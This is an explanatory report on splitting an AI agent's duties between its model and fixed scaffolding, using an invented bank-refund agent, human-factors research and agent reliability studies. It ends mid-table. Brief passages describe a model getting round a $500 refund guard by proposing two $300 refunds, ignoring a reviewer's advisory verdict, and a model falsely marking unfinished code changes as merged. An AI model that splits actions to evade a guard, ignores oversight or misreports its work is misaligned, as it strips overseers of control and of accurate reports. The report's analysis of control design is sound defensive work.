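# Dividing Duties Between an AI Agent's Model and Its Fixed Scaffolding

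## What an agent's scaffolding does, and what it means to assign a duty

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model works on a task using tools, for example to search files, run commands, query a database or send a payment. The model itself only takes in text and produces text. On its own, it keeps no memory between calls and stops after a single answer, as the model-hosting company Hugging Face explains in *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). Ordinary software gives the model its text, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and calls the model again with the results.

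For each part of the work, whoever builds an agent therefore chooses whether the model decides each time or the software follows a rule written in advance. A bank might let a model judge whether a caller has proved their identity, or it might have code require a matching passcode. The choice affects how often the agent is right, how easily people can inspect it, and how it handles cases nobody foresaw.

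### One turn of the loop

As an invented example, an agent handles disputed card payments at a bank. A customer writes that a hotel charged her $84 twice and she wants one payment back.

The software first assembles a text for the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this step for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The text contains standing instructions, a list of tools with the arguments each takes, a message about what the agent may do without asking, a note on the working environment, and finally the user's request. The bank's version would contain its dispute policy, tools for searching transactions and issuing refunds, and the customer's message.

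The model then produces either a reply to the customer or a tool call. A tool call is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments, here perhaps a transaction search with a card number and two dates. Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that this structure matters because software can check each argument and record the request before anything happens. The call has no effect until the software runs it. In the coding agent that *From Prompt to Harness* (2026) builds from scratch, for example, a proposed file change remains part of the model's response until the software accepts and dispatches the call.

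Next the software runs the search and gets back two charges of $84. It appends the call and the result to the earlier text and sends all of it to the model again. The model keeps no memory between calls, so this transcript is its only record of what has happened so far. The transcript cannot grow forever, because a model can process only a limited amount of text in one call (its context window). When a conversation in Codex passes a set length, the software replaces it with a shorter substitute, which is called compaction.

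The cycle repeats until the model produces a response without a tool call. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, uses the example of a request to fix some failing tests. The model calls tools to run the tests, then to read two files, then to edit one of them and run the tests again, and finally it writes a closing sentence. Anthropic calls each of these round trips a turn, while Bolin uses "turn" for the whole run from request to reply. Anthropic's sense is more useful for dividing up work because software can step in at every round trip. By default, the model ends the run by not calling another tool. A developer can cap the number of turns or the money spent, but Anthropic's software sets neither limit on its own.

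Scaffolding can do all this with little code. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agents, most of them for programming. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines: a loop, one tool, a list of messages, and limits on cost and steps. Its reported scores on a standard set of software repairs fall in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger. The comparison is loose because the scores come from different models and dates, but it suggests that much of the code in the large systems serves purposes other than finishing the task. The paper lists safety, error recovery and cost control among those purposes.

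The surrounding software still affects how well an agent performs. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a test of 50 mobile-programming tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% inside one product and 12% inside another. Those scores represent one task and six tasks, too few to estimate the ratio precisely. The paper also cites a test on reproducing published research, where GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks with software built for the purpose and 6.7% with a general-purpose agent.

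### Model, scaffolding, duty and discretion

The software around the model has no agreed name. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for what the model works from, such as its instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the code that runs the loop, but acknowledges that many products call the whole thing a harness. Barbaste and colleagues treat the words as near-synonyms, with "harness" leaning towards the finished product. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) uses "harness" in its subtitle. Gertler and colleagues considered separating what developers assemble beforehand from what runs later, but dropped the distinction because agents keep reassembling the first part during the run. That seems right, and the distinction is of little help in dividing up work anyway. In this report, *scaffolding* means all of it: loop, tools, memory, checks and limits. The *model* is the trained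 language model, and the *agent* is the two together.

*Harnessing LLMs for Reliable Academic Supervision* (2026) places the boundary between model and scaffolding at the points where the model's unpredictable output passes into deterministic code. At these points, a designer can leave a decision to the model or take it away.

A *duty* is a responsibility that some part of the system must fulfill. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists six that scaffolding handles: observation, context, control, action, state, and verification with governance. The list doesn't specify whether the model or the scaffolding *decides* each matter. Scaffolding carries out every action in every agent, because a model can only produce text. A duty is assigned to the model if the model's output decides what the scaffolding does, and to the scaffolding if code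 decides regardless of that output. *Discretion* is the model's freedom to decide case by case, with no code fixing the answer. A quick way to find it is to imagine the model giving a different output at that point. If that would change what happens to a customer's money, for example, the model has discretion over the money.

The dispute agent has seven duties, and either party could in principle own each of them.

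| Duty | Left to the model | Fixed in the scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | The model asks questions and decides when the answers suffice | Code unlocks the other tools only after a passcode matches |
| Gather evidence | The model picks which records to look up | Code fetches the same records for every case |
| Judge the claim | The model weighs the customer's account against the records | Code applies a formula, such as two equal charges within a day |
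| Choose the next step | The model may propose any tool at any time | A stored procedure permits only certain steps after each step |
| Issue the refund | The model names an amount and the payment goes out | Code computes the amount and refuses any other |
| Record the case | The model writes a note when it sees fit | Code saves every call and result |
| Decide that the case is finished | The model stops calling tools | Code closes the case only when a refund or a refusal is on file |

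The rows run roughly from taking in information to acting on it, much like the four stages into which human-factors researchers divide automation. Some duties are easy to assign. Code can save a record reliably, and a bank would probably gain little by leaving that to the model. Judging the claim is harder to assign. A formula can catch a double charge at a hotel, but it can't assess a customer's complaint that the room was not the one in the photographs. The duties also depend on one another. Even if code computes a refund to the cent, the wrong person gets paid if the model misjudged the claim.

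At least one real bank dispute service gives AI a limited role. In the service, from Visa and the software company ServiceNow, AI agents analyse current and past data for the bank's employees but do not resolve disputes, according to American Banker's *Visa, Mastercard accelerate AI tools for businesses*. The research nearest to the invented agent gives the model far more to do. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated bank with 97 support tasks, including disputed transactions, and 698 documents of products and rules. A typical task takes nine or ten tool calls. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, and the model has to learn by reading the bank's rules and the card's recent history that it must cancel the card instead.

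### Three ways to impose a rule

Suppose the bank decides that no refund above $500 may go out without an employee's approval. It can impose this rule in three ways.

The easiest way to assign a duty is to write it in the prompt. The model then sees the instruction at every call and will probably comply. But if it proposes a $600 refund that the prompt forbids, the scaffolding will still issue it. Gertler and colleagues class written guidance as context that the model can see, not as an enforced permission, and place mandatory checks outside the model's discretion. In *What makes a harness a harness*, Macedo (2026) calls polite instruction the weakest of controls, arguing that a cornered model tends to produce whatever answer seems to satisfy the request.

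Written instructions can strongly influence an agent's behaviour even though they only weakly guarantee it. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026) took the control logic of three existing agents, rewrote its policy as plain prose, and gave the prose to a general agent as instructions. The prompted version solved 77% of a set of real software issues, against 67% for the original code. It scored 57.3% against 36% on command-line tasks, and 47.9% against 47.1% on desktop tasks. The comparison is imperfect because the prose ran on a different base agent, and other researchers had tuned the command-line code for another model. The scores also measure finished tasks rather than how often an agent kept a particular rule, which is what the bank would want to know about its $500 limit. Pan and colleagues left tests, parsing and the isolation of running programs in code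 because those need exact, reproducible behaviour.

The bank could instead have a second model review each refund. The scaffolding holds the proposed payment, shows it to the reviewer along with the policy, and pays only if the reviewer approves. Barbaste and colleagues found a reviewer of this kind in Codex, alongside fixed policy rules and an operating-system sandbox that restricts what commands can reach. The acting model no longer makes the final decision, provided that code enforces the reviewer's verdict. If the verdict is only returned as advice, the acting model can ignore it. Even a binding verdict leaves discretion in the system, because the reviewer also decides case by case. The reviewer can err, and the acting model may have written some of the text the reviewer relies on. But the reviewer can check things that code cannot express, such as whether the customer's story is plausible.

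The bank can instead enforce the rule in code. The scaffolding compares the amount with 500 and does not call the payment tool unless an approval is on file. This meets Macedo's criterion that a control must work whether or not the model cooperates. A cap on the number of tool calls also meets it, but a line in a log does not. Of the three methods, only enforcement in code removes discretion over the matter from every model, including any checker.

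Enforcement in code, though, removes the model's discretion only over what the code tests. When Anthropic's software denies a tool call, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. A model that is denied a $600 refund might propose two $300 refunds, and a rule that checks each payment separately would allow both. Enforcement may also not cover every tool. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the agent's own command-line tool, so tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. Enforcement can be combined with instructions. Codex both enforces its sandbox and describes it in the prompt, which presumably means the model proposes fewer actions that would fail.

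### Success on every run

Models don't always respond to the same task in the same way, which is why *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) calls for repeated test runs. This matters more to a bank than to most organizations. If an agent refunds a double charge on Monday and refuses to refund an identical one on Tuesday, an average score won't show the inconsistency.

The usual measure is Pass^k, which *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines as the share of tasks that succeed on all k runs when each task is run k times. The measure comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. The agent must follow explicit rules on such things as refunds and change fees, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o completed 61% of the retail tasks on a single run and 25%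 on all eight runs.

Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task, independently on each run. The chance that three runs all succeed is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so its Pass^3 is about 51%. Pass@k instead counts tasks that succeeded *at least once* in k runs, so the same agent's pass@3 is 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) computes both from the same three attempts, as measures of consistent and of occasional success. The 99% may be the relevant number for a programmer who can run tests and discard the failures. The 51% may be more relevant to a bank issuing refunds, because it cannot send a refund three times and keep the best one.

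The 51% figure holds only if all tasks are equally hard for the agent, and real tasks are not. If the agent always succeeds on 60% of tasks and succeeds half the time on the other 40%, its average is still 80%, but its Pass^3 is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.125, or 65%. With independent runs, 51% is the lowest Pass^3 possible for an average of 80%.

Measured results are far above that floor. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, with 20 runs per task. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single runs and completed 47.5% of tasks on all 20. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have completed only about 0.03% on all 20. Kimi-K3, a Chinese model with public weights, succeeded on 57.4% of single runs but completed only 17.6% of tasks every time, which widened its gap to Claude Opus 5 from nine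 points to thirty. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of tasks at least once and 11% every time. In the simulated bank of Shi and colleagues, the best single-run result in March 2026 was 25.5%, and no agent completed more than 13.4% of tasks on all four runs.

When fixed code performs a duty, it returns the same output for the same input, so it adds no variation between runs. A mistake in the code's rule therefore affects all k runs.

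## What research on people and machines says about dividing work

Long before language models existed, engineers were dividing work between consistent machines and flexible people, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and power plant operators. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, call this decision *function allocation* and have argued about how to make it since 1951. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed that debate in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role of Automation* because new reactors will probably be highly automated, which changes the operators' jobs.

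### The Fitts list

In 1950 ten psychologists began planning a research programme for American air traffic control. They had to consider what people and machines should each do in a future system. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) answered in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* with eleven statements about whether people or machines were better at particular tasks.

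| People did better | Machines of the day did better |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast to signals, and applying great force smoothly and exactly |
| Recognising patterns in light or sound | Repeating routine tasks |
| Improvising and adapting procedures | Holding information briefly, then wiping it completely |
| Keeping a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part when needed | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
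| Inductive reasoning, from cases to a general rule | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Read literally, the Fitts list assigns each function to whichever party does it better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) points out that Fitts and his colleagues compared people only with "present-day machines" and added that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do. They also recognised that cost, training and the upkeep of skills might affect the choice. Their caution was justified, because in 1951 they could write that nobody had built a machine capable of inductive reasoning, and sixty years later de Winter and Dodou could point to machine learning.

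The psychologists also urged great caution in assuming that a person can watch an automatic system and take over when it fails, a job that designers still routinely give to people. They reasoned that a controller who has not been following the traffic cannot make sensible decisions about it in an emergency. The foreword to the report mentions a more radical idea, that machines should do most of the monitoring, and predicts that some readers will object.

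Fitts himself later turned against the list, and in 1962 he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". He had also noticed a paradox that critics later used against him. To compare a person with a machine at some function, a designer has to describe the function precisely, but anyone who can describe it precisely enough can build a machine to do it. The human column then contains only what nobody has managed to describe yet. De Winter and Dodou reject the paradox, arguing that the list credits people with abilities that have no mechanical description. One of their examples was induction, which machines can now do, so their reply is weaker now than when they made it.

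The paradox also applies to building an agent. The bank can put "two equal charges within a day" into code because somebody has specified that rule. Nobody has specified how to judge a complaint that a hotel room did not match its photographs, so the bank leaves such complaints to the model. Without a specification, the bank will also have trouble checking the model's decisions on them.

### Levels and stages of automation

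The list does not cover functions that two parties share. Elsewhere in the same report, though, Fitts and colleagues distinguished four arrangements for air traffic control, ranging from full automation to human control aided by good displays. Later designers adopted a scale from research on remotely operated underwater vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) described its ten levels. Johnson's report for NASA, *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck Automation*, sets them out roughly as follows.

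| Level | Division between person and computer |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to handing it over for execution |
| 2 | The computer works out the options |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person may ignore |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
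| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if asked |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to report |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it |

A single step on this scale can change the outcome. Suppose an employee at the bank is too busy to look at a proposed refund. At level 5 the customer gets no money, and at level 6 the payment goes out. But from level 7 to level 9, the computer does the same work and only the employee's knowledge of it changes. So the scale combines two questions, who decides and who finds out. It doesn't cover who collected the evidence for the decision.

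*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action, and carrying the action out. A designer can choose a different level of automation for each stage, from fully manual to fully automatic. For example, a system might collect data automatically but leave every decision to a person.

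Parasuraman and colleagues' primary criterion for choosing a type and level of automation is how it affects the performance of the people who work with it. De Winter and Dodou list the usual worries: misplaced trust, fading skills, a weaker grasp of the situation, and disrupted workload. The secondary criteria are the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. This order may surprise a software developer, who would probably start with reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues put human performance first because automation changes what people do and gives them new coordination work, rather than only replacing some of their effort.

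Researchers dispute whether levels of automation predict anything. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning re-examined 18 experiments that other researchers had pooled to measure the effects of more automation. Only four had participants who were not students. Jamieson and Skraaning added their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scale simulator. Across these four studies and their own, the rank correlation between degree of automation and routine performance was zero in three, −0.8 in one and +1 in another. They doubted the ranking method itself, so the individual figures deserve little weight, but it is hard to see any pattern in them. They accepted that predictions based on levels may hold for simple tasks.

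Airlines have had similar trouble. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation report on airlines that wrote rigid levels of automation into their policies, then dropped them because pilots combine an aircraft's automatic features in ways that don't fit a fixed order of levels. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the approach and argues that both simpler and more elaborate versions can help designers. The four stages seem useful for describing an agent's design, but a single number for the whole agent would hide most of what a designer needs to know.

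### The dispute agent in these terms

The obvious way to apply this research to an agent is to treat the model as the person and the scaffolding as the machine. The duties of the bank's dispute agent then fit the four stages fairly easily. The agent acquires information when it identifies the customer and gathers evidence, and it analyzes that information when it judges the claim. It selects an action when it chooses the next step or decides that the case is finished, and it carries out actions when it issues the refund and records the case.

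In one plausible design, code matches the passcode and fetches the transactions. The model decides whether the hotel charged twice, then whether to pay, refuse or ask another question, and code computes the amount and sends it. The first and last of these four stages are highly automated, and the middle two are hardly automated at all. De Winter and Dodou quote a 1999 description of industrial systems that divided work the same way. Machines collected the data and ran the automatic controls, while operators did the diagnosis, planning and deciding.

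A designer can also split a single stage between code and the model. Code might flag any two equal charges within a day and leave the model to decide whether there is a real problem, since a family can book two identical rooms. This resembles level 3 of the 1978 scale, with the model in the role of the person, who may ignore the computer's suggestion.

The scale also omits a common arrangement in which the model proposes an action and a guard (a check in code, outside the acting model) can block it. This gives the veto to the less flexible of the two, whereas at level 5 a computer proposes and a person approves. A guard works only when the objection is easy to state in code, as the $500 limit is.

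Four of the six human strengths on the Fitts list describe a language model fairly well: recognising patterns, improvising, reasoning from cases and exercising judgement. A fifth, detecting faint signals, isn't needed to handle a refund. The sixth, long-term memory, is now split between the model and code. The model has general knowledge from its training but keeps nothing about the customer between calls, so a database must hold the case. Most of the machine column still fits code, including erasing information, since the model cannot remove a passage from its own context window without the scaffolding. Deduction is now a shared strength. A model can follow a policy through several conditions, but code does the arithmetic exactly and with almost no computation.

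The comparison with people is weaker in other respects. Fitts and colleagues based their list on what psychologists knew about human limits, including fatigue, boredom and inattention. A model does not get bored by repetitive work, so one of the main reasons for giving routine work to machines does not apply. The advice still holds because models, like people, are inconsistent, as Li and colleagues showed with repeated runs. Jordan, who criticised the list in 1963, reduced it to the idea that people are flexible but inconsistent while machines are consistent but inflexible.

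Models don't get bored, which also makes them better candidates than people for the monitoring that worried the psychologists in 1951. A second model can read every proposed payment without its attention lapsing, though it may still judge them badly.

The 1951 warning concerned machines, because people would have much the same abilities in 1961. In an agent, the model is the flexible party, and it changes faster than the fixed code. AI companies replace their models every few months, while a bank may run the same payment code for a decade. If the bank fixes a duty in code because the current model is bad at it, that reason may expire within the year. The reason will probably last longer if the duty needs the same answer every time.

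Performance data are much easier to collect on models than on people. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a complaint from 1985 that allocation methods need large quantities of data on human performance, fitted to the conditions of each new design, and that such data "probably never will" exist. Li and colleagues had language models repeat hundreds of tasks twenty times each with no memory of earlier attempts, which no reactor crew could do. A bank can therefore measure how well a model performs each duty before assigning that duty to it. Cockpit designers could seldom do this with pilots. The bank has to repeat the measurement whenever it changes the model.

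Finally, a person usually oversees an agent, so the bank has to divide the work among the model, the scaffolding and the employee who approves large refunds. Changing how the model and the scaffolding divide their work can also change the employee's share. If code begins to reject doubtful refunds automatically, for instance, the employee may stop seeing the cases that would have shown how the model goes wrong. The older research applies directly to the employee, who, unlike the model, gets tired and bored.

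### The objection to asking who does what

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, rejected dividing work by listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at", which the title abbreviates as "MABA-MABA". Such lists assume that a designer can give one function of a person's job to a machine and leave the rest of the job as it was. Dekker and Woods argued that the rest always changes, because automation transforms the work and people have to adapt their skills and routines to it. They wanted designers to ask instead how people and machines can get along.

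A 1994 crash at Nagoya, which Johnson's NASA report describes, shows what they had in mind. The first officer was trying to continue a landing while the autopilot was in a mode for abandoning it. He controlled the elevators and the autopilot controlled the thrust and the horizontal stabiliser, so the two were working against each other. He did not know that the resistance he felt in the control column came from the autopilot, and the autopilot could not treat his hard push as a signal to disengage. Both were performing functions they were able to perform. The danger came from how those functions interacted and from what information each had about the other, which a list of who was better at what would not have revealed.

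The same thing can happen on a small scale at the bank. Suppose the developers move evidence gathering from the model into code that fetches the same types of records for every dispute. The model still judges the claim, but it can no longer search until it has enough evidence or follow up on an odd result. If a record is missing, the model may be unable to tell whether it doesn't exist or the code never looked for it. A limit on refunds also changes the model's work, because the model must now interpret refusals and decide what to try next.

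The objection applies only partly to models. Pilots who rely on an autopilot can lose some of their skill at flying by hand, as Fitts and colleagues warned. A model does not get worse at searching records because code has done the searching for a month, but it does not get used to the code either. An employee might learn that the fetching tool misses refunds made on Sundays, and allow for it. A model that starts every case afresh will keep missing those refunds unless its instructions mention the gap or it discovers the gap again during the case.

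De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list against Dekker and Woods by judging it as a scientific theory. They think it meets six criteria for such a theory: its assumptions are plausible, its explanation agrees with what is known, people can understand it, it is simple, it describes existing systems well, and it extends to new ones. Its central regularity is that people automate what machines do better, and in aviation, robotics and driving, machines have taken over the routine tasks. They argue that one can't tell from theories about teamwork whether to automate a given function, and that these theories are so general that evidence can hardly count against them. They also show that the 1951 report already described many of the problems that later critics raised, including lost skills and failed takeovers.

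This defends the report well but the list less well. De Winter and Dodou say the theory is meant to explain allocations people have already made, not to guide engineers, but a developer deciding whether code should judge a refund needs guidance. A theory can also pass a test of simplicity because it omits how functions affect one another, and that omission was the original complaint.

Agent designers still have to ask who does what, contrary to Dekker and Woods's view that designers should stop asking. For every duty, the scaffolding either acts on the model's output or ignores it, so whoever writes that code allocates the duty, whether or not they think of it that way. Dekker and Woods's objection does show that the answer is incomplete until the designer has also worked out what the model and the scaffolding need from each other.

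Researchers on *interdependence* have tried to make that second part concrete. Slides from 2017 by IHMC, a Florida research institute, define it as the complementary relationships that parties rely on to manage their dependencies in joint activity. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, put it at the centre of a method for designing robots that behave less like tools and more like teammates. Their later account of the method, written with Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Sierhuis, reduces it to three requirements: observability, predictability and directability. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had already named two of these, arguing that people must be able to see what an automated system is doing and will do next, and must be able to direct it.

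These requirements are easy to apply to software, such as a guard that blocks a $600 refund. The result is observable if the model receives a message explaining the reason, rather than just an error code or no response. It is predictable if the model's instructions state the limit in advance, much as OpenAI's Codex describes its sandbox in the prompt. Directability requires a permitted way forward, such as a tool that sends the case to an employee, who can then approve the payment or tell the agent to stop. The guard still enforces the limit, but these measures affect what the model does after reaching it, and possibly whether it tries to get round it.

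### What a sound allocation requires

Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, still asked who does what but set conditions on the answer. The basic one is that each party must be able to perform every function it receives. It must also be able to perform them all together. A model might judge claims well and write good case notes when tested on each separately, yet do both worse when it also has to handle an angry customer and keep track of nine tool calls.

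The whole set includes the *teamwork* that a division creates. Feigh and Pritchett use this term for the work the parties must do to coordinate, as distinct from *taskwork*, which the goal itself requires. If code takes over the identity check, for example, somebody must decide how the model receives the result, what it tells a customer whose passcode fails, and what happens if the customer asks for a different account halfway through. Each of these can go wrong even when the passcode check works perfectly. A division is worth making only if its benefits outweigh this extra work, and handing over a whole duty will usually create less of it than splitting one.

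Some duties are hard to separate. In an aircraft, the pilot's control of pitch and the automatic control of thrust both affect speed, so each must take account of the other. Judging a claim and computing a refund are similarly connected. If the model concludes that the hotel owes the customer one night out of three, code that can only return a duplicate charge will pay either too much or nothing. Feigh and Pritchett add that many such problems appear only when the system is running, in simulation or in real use. For an agent, this means testing the complete loop on whole cases, because separate tests of the model and the code would miss these problems.

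They also say that designers should allocate functions deliberately, before building the technology. The usual alternative is *leftover allocation*. Johnson's report, to which both Feigh and Pritchett contributed, describes how engineers automate whatever they can in cockpits and people "pick up" the rest. The remaining tasks may not form a sensible job. Pilots retype instructions from air traffic control into the flight computer, set the flaps and landing gear by hand, and watch for anything unusual. The report calls this incoherence and lists it as one of eight problems with allocations. Another is that people have to watch for the limits of the conditions in which the automation works.

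*Function Allocation* (2025), a review from Idaho National Laboratory, starts with whether complete automation is mandatory, perhaps for safety, and whether it is achievable. If either answer is no, designers have to divide the work. These are sensible opening questions for each of an agent's duties as well. But a designer who stops there will get a leftover allocation, because the questions cover only what the machine must or can do, not whether the remaining work makes sense.

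In an agent, leftover duties can fall to the model, the scaffolding or the employee. A team that codes everything it can will leave the model with a few isolated judgements and little information about the case. A team that starts with a free-running model and adds a rule after each mishap will end up with a set of guards that nobody designed as a whole. The employee can receive leftovers from both the model and the scaffolding: refunds over $500, cases the model failed to resolve, and cases where the model's decision conflicted with a guard. These have little in common except that the agent did not finish them, and an employee who sees only such cases will have a poor idea of how ordinary ones go.

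When engineers allocate functions by capability alone, they often give authority and responsibility to different parties. In Johnson's report, a party has *authority* over a function if it has the resources to perform it, and *responsibility* if others will hold it accountable for the outcome. In 1995 an American Airlines crew near Cali, Colombia, selected the wrong one of two waypoints that shared a one-letter code, and the aircraft followed the resulting path into mountains. The flight computer managed the path, but the pilots were still responsible for keeping clear of the terrain. This kind of mismatch creates extra work, because the responsible party has to keep checking what the other one does. Woods in 1985 called it a double bind when the responsible party also lacks the means to judge and step in.

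Every agent has some mismatch of this kind. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) observe in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* that only people can be held responsible for consequences, and only people decide how much authority to delegate. The bank's staff remain responsible whatever it gives to the model or to code, so the designer needs to ask whether they have enough authority to match. An employee who must approve a $600 refund based on the model's one-line summary does not have enough. She would need the two transactions, the customer's own words, enough time to read them, and a button that actually stops the payment.

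A milder version can arise between the model and the scaffolding. If the prompt tells the model never to refund the wrong person, but code checks the customer's identity and passes on only the word "verified", the model cannot follow that instruction. It may ignore the instruction or question customers whom the code has already cleared. The designer can show the model more of the check or drop the instruction.

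Bradshaw and colleagues also consider how much authority to delegate. They divide autonomy into *self-sufficiency*, the ability to manage a task without help, and *self-directedness*, freedom from outside control. Self-directedness is close to what discretion means for a model. Giving a machine more freedom than its ability warrants is over-trust, and giving it less is under-reliance. Their example of under-reliance is the early Mars rovers, which a large team of NASA engineers managed in detail because a failure would have been so expensive. NASA may well have been right. Ability and freedom can also differ from one duty to the next within a single machine, which is one reason Bradshaw and colleagues reject a single scale of autonomy. The same model might deserve wide discretion over which records to read, where a poor choice wastes a few seconds, and none over which account receives the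 money.

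## Choosing the next step

Will Larson's *Building an internal agent* describes a small job that a model did unreliably until a script took over. Engineers at Imprint, where Larson works, post links to proposed code changes in a chat channel for colleagues to review. Once a change was merged into the codebase, someone was supposed to mark the message as merged, but people often forgot. Larson gave a model written instructions to fetch the last ten messages, extract the link from each, look up the change on GitHub, and mark the message if the change had been merged or closed.

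This mostly worked, but the model sometimes marked unmerged changes, and then nobody looked at them. Even occasional errors of this kind made the marks useless, because a false mark hides unfinished work, while a missing one only wastes a few seconds of a reader's time. Larson added a setting that puts a Python script in control of a workflow instead of the model. The script has the same tools and can call a model for a particular step, but its code determines what happens next.

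Larson doesn't say whether the model skipped the lookup or misread its result, but the script prevents both errors. The rewrite was easy because the instructions were already close to a program. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can almost always convert one of these prompts into a script on the first attempt. Imprint still starts every workflow with the model and moves it to code only if the model is too unreliable or too slow. That works when mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice, but it would be a poor way for a bank to learn which of its refund procedures need a script.

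### From a free choice to a fixed route

A model can have complete freedom over the next step. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes agents for mathematical research in which one model, the orchestrator, picks every action. Code records each task's dependencies and state, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct them from the conversation. Freedom makes sense here because nobody can list the steps of an undiscovered proof in advance.

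More often, the people who deploy an agent already have a procedure. They can put it in the prompt, as Larson did, but then the model must work out at every call which step it has reached and what comes next. They can add an outside tracker that records progress and reports to the acting model what is still missing, though the acting model still chooses each action. Or code can track the current step, give the model one step at a time, and move on only after the code accepts the result.

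Salesforce, which sells business software, uses code to move from step to step in the version of its Agentforce product released in February 2026. A developer writes a script, a compiler turns it into a workflow graph, and an engine moves through the graph. Salesforce says the transitions between nodes never involve a model. In the previous version, the model made every choice, and agents sometimes sent customers back to steps they had already finished. In the new version, a model still picks among the available actions within a node, and it usually decides which part of the graph a customer's request belongs to.

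Even when an agent follows a workflow graph, the model may still choose the route. In LangGraph, a popular library for building agents, developers define the nodes and edges, but a model's output can select the edge while the agent is running, as *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) points out. Two products with the same workflow diagram may therefore give their models very different amounts of discretion.

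*LLM-as-Code* (2026) makes an uncompromising case for letting code choose the next step. A model's output is sampled from a probability distribution, so a model asked what to do next can choose the wrong step even when the right one is far more likely. On this view, a better model doesn't solve the problem, because exact repetition and correct stopping need a guarantee that sampling cannot give. Small error rates do add up. If a model picks the right step 98% of the time, independently at each step, it completes twenty steps without error in 67% of runs, and the chance of three error-free runs in a row is only 30%.

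But a wrong step doesn't always ruin a run, because the model may notice and correct it. And code can follow a branch only if something has evaluated its condition. If a dispute procedure branches on whether the customer recognises the merchant, a model has to answer from the conversation, and that answer is also a sample. Code that chooses the next step can stop the model from skipping the question or jumping straight to a refund, but it can't make the answer right. The argument from sampling therefore doesn't show how much an agent gains when code chooses the next step, and experiments are needed to find out.

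### A bank policy turned into a graph

BMO Financial Group, a Canadian bank, is evaluating a system of this kind in an internal pilot. *STAGE* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes its division of work as "the LLM owns local meaning while code owns control".

Before any customer appears, a pipeline that uses Claude Opus 4.8 splits the written policy into segments and extracts individual rules and actions, along with the conditions that lead from one action to another. It groups related rules into the nodes of a graph, sized to suit the model that will run them. Each node gets the rules for its own task, the tools that task needs, and a required format for its result. Software checks that the graph has a valid structure and covers the policy. People then review and approve the graph, which stays fixed from then on.

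When a case arrives, a piece of ordinary software called the coordinator takes it through the graph. At each node:

1. The coordinator gives the model the node's rules and tools, together with a snapshot of a shared memory that holds the facts established so far.
2. The model works on that one task, calling the node's tools as needed.
3. The model returns a *typed result*, which has set fields for its findings and the evidence behind them. The coordinator rejects a result that doesn't fit, and the model has to try again.
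4. The coordinator writes the accepted findings to memory and follows an edge to the next node. Where the route branches, the result can select only among outcomes that the graph declares.

In the invented dispute agent, the model might have to decide at one node whether the customer reported the charge in time. It would read the dates and the customer's message and return "yes", along with the record it relied on. It could not issue a refund there, because the node has no tool for that, and it would not have the rules on refund amounts.

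Luo and colleagues compared STAGE with a single agent loop that receives the complete policy and manages its own progress, using the same model for both in each comparison. Three workflows come from public benchmarks and cover a referral abuse investigation, customer service for a shop, and customer service for a telephone company. The other two come from the bank. Smart Dispute covers disputed card transactions, much like the invented agent, and the other checks paystubs for fraud. The researchers tested four models on the public workflows and three on the bank's, making 18 comparisons. STAGE did better in all of them, both on single runs and on Pass^3.

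| Workflow | Nodes (decisions) | Single loop, Pass^3 | STAGE, Pass^3 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
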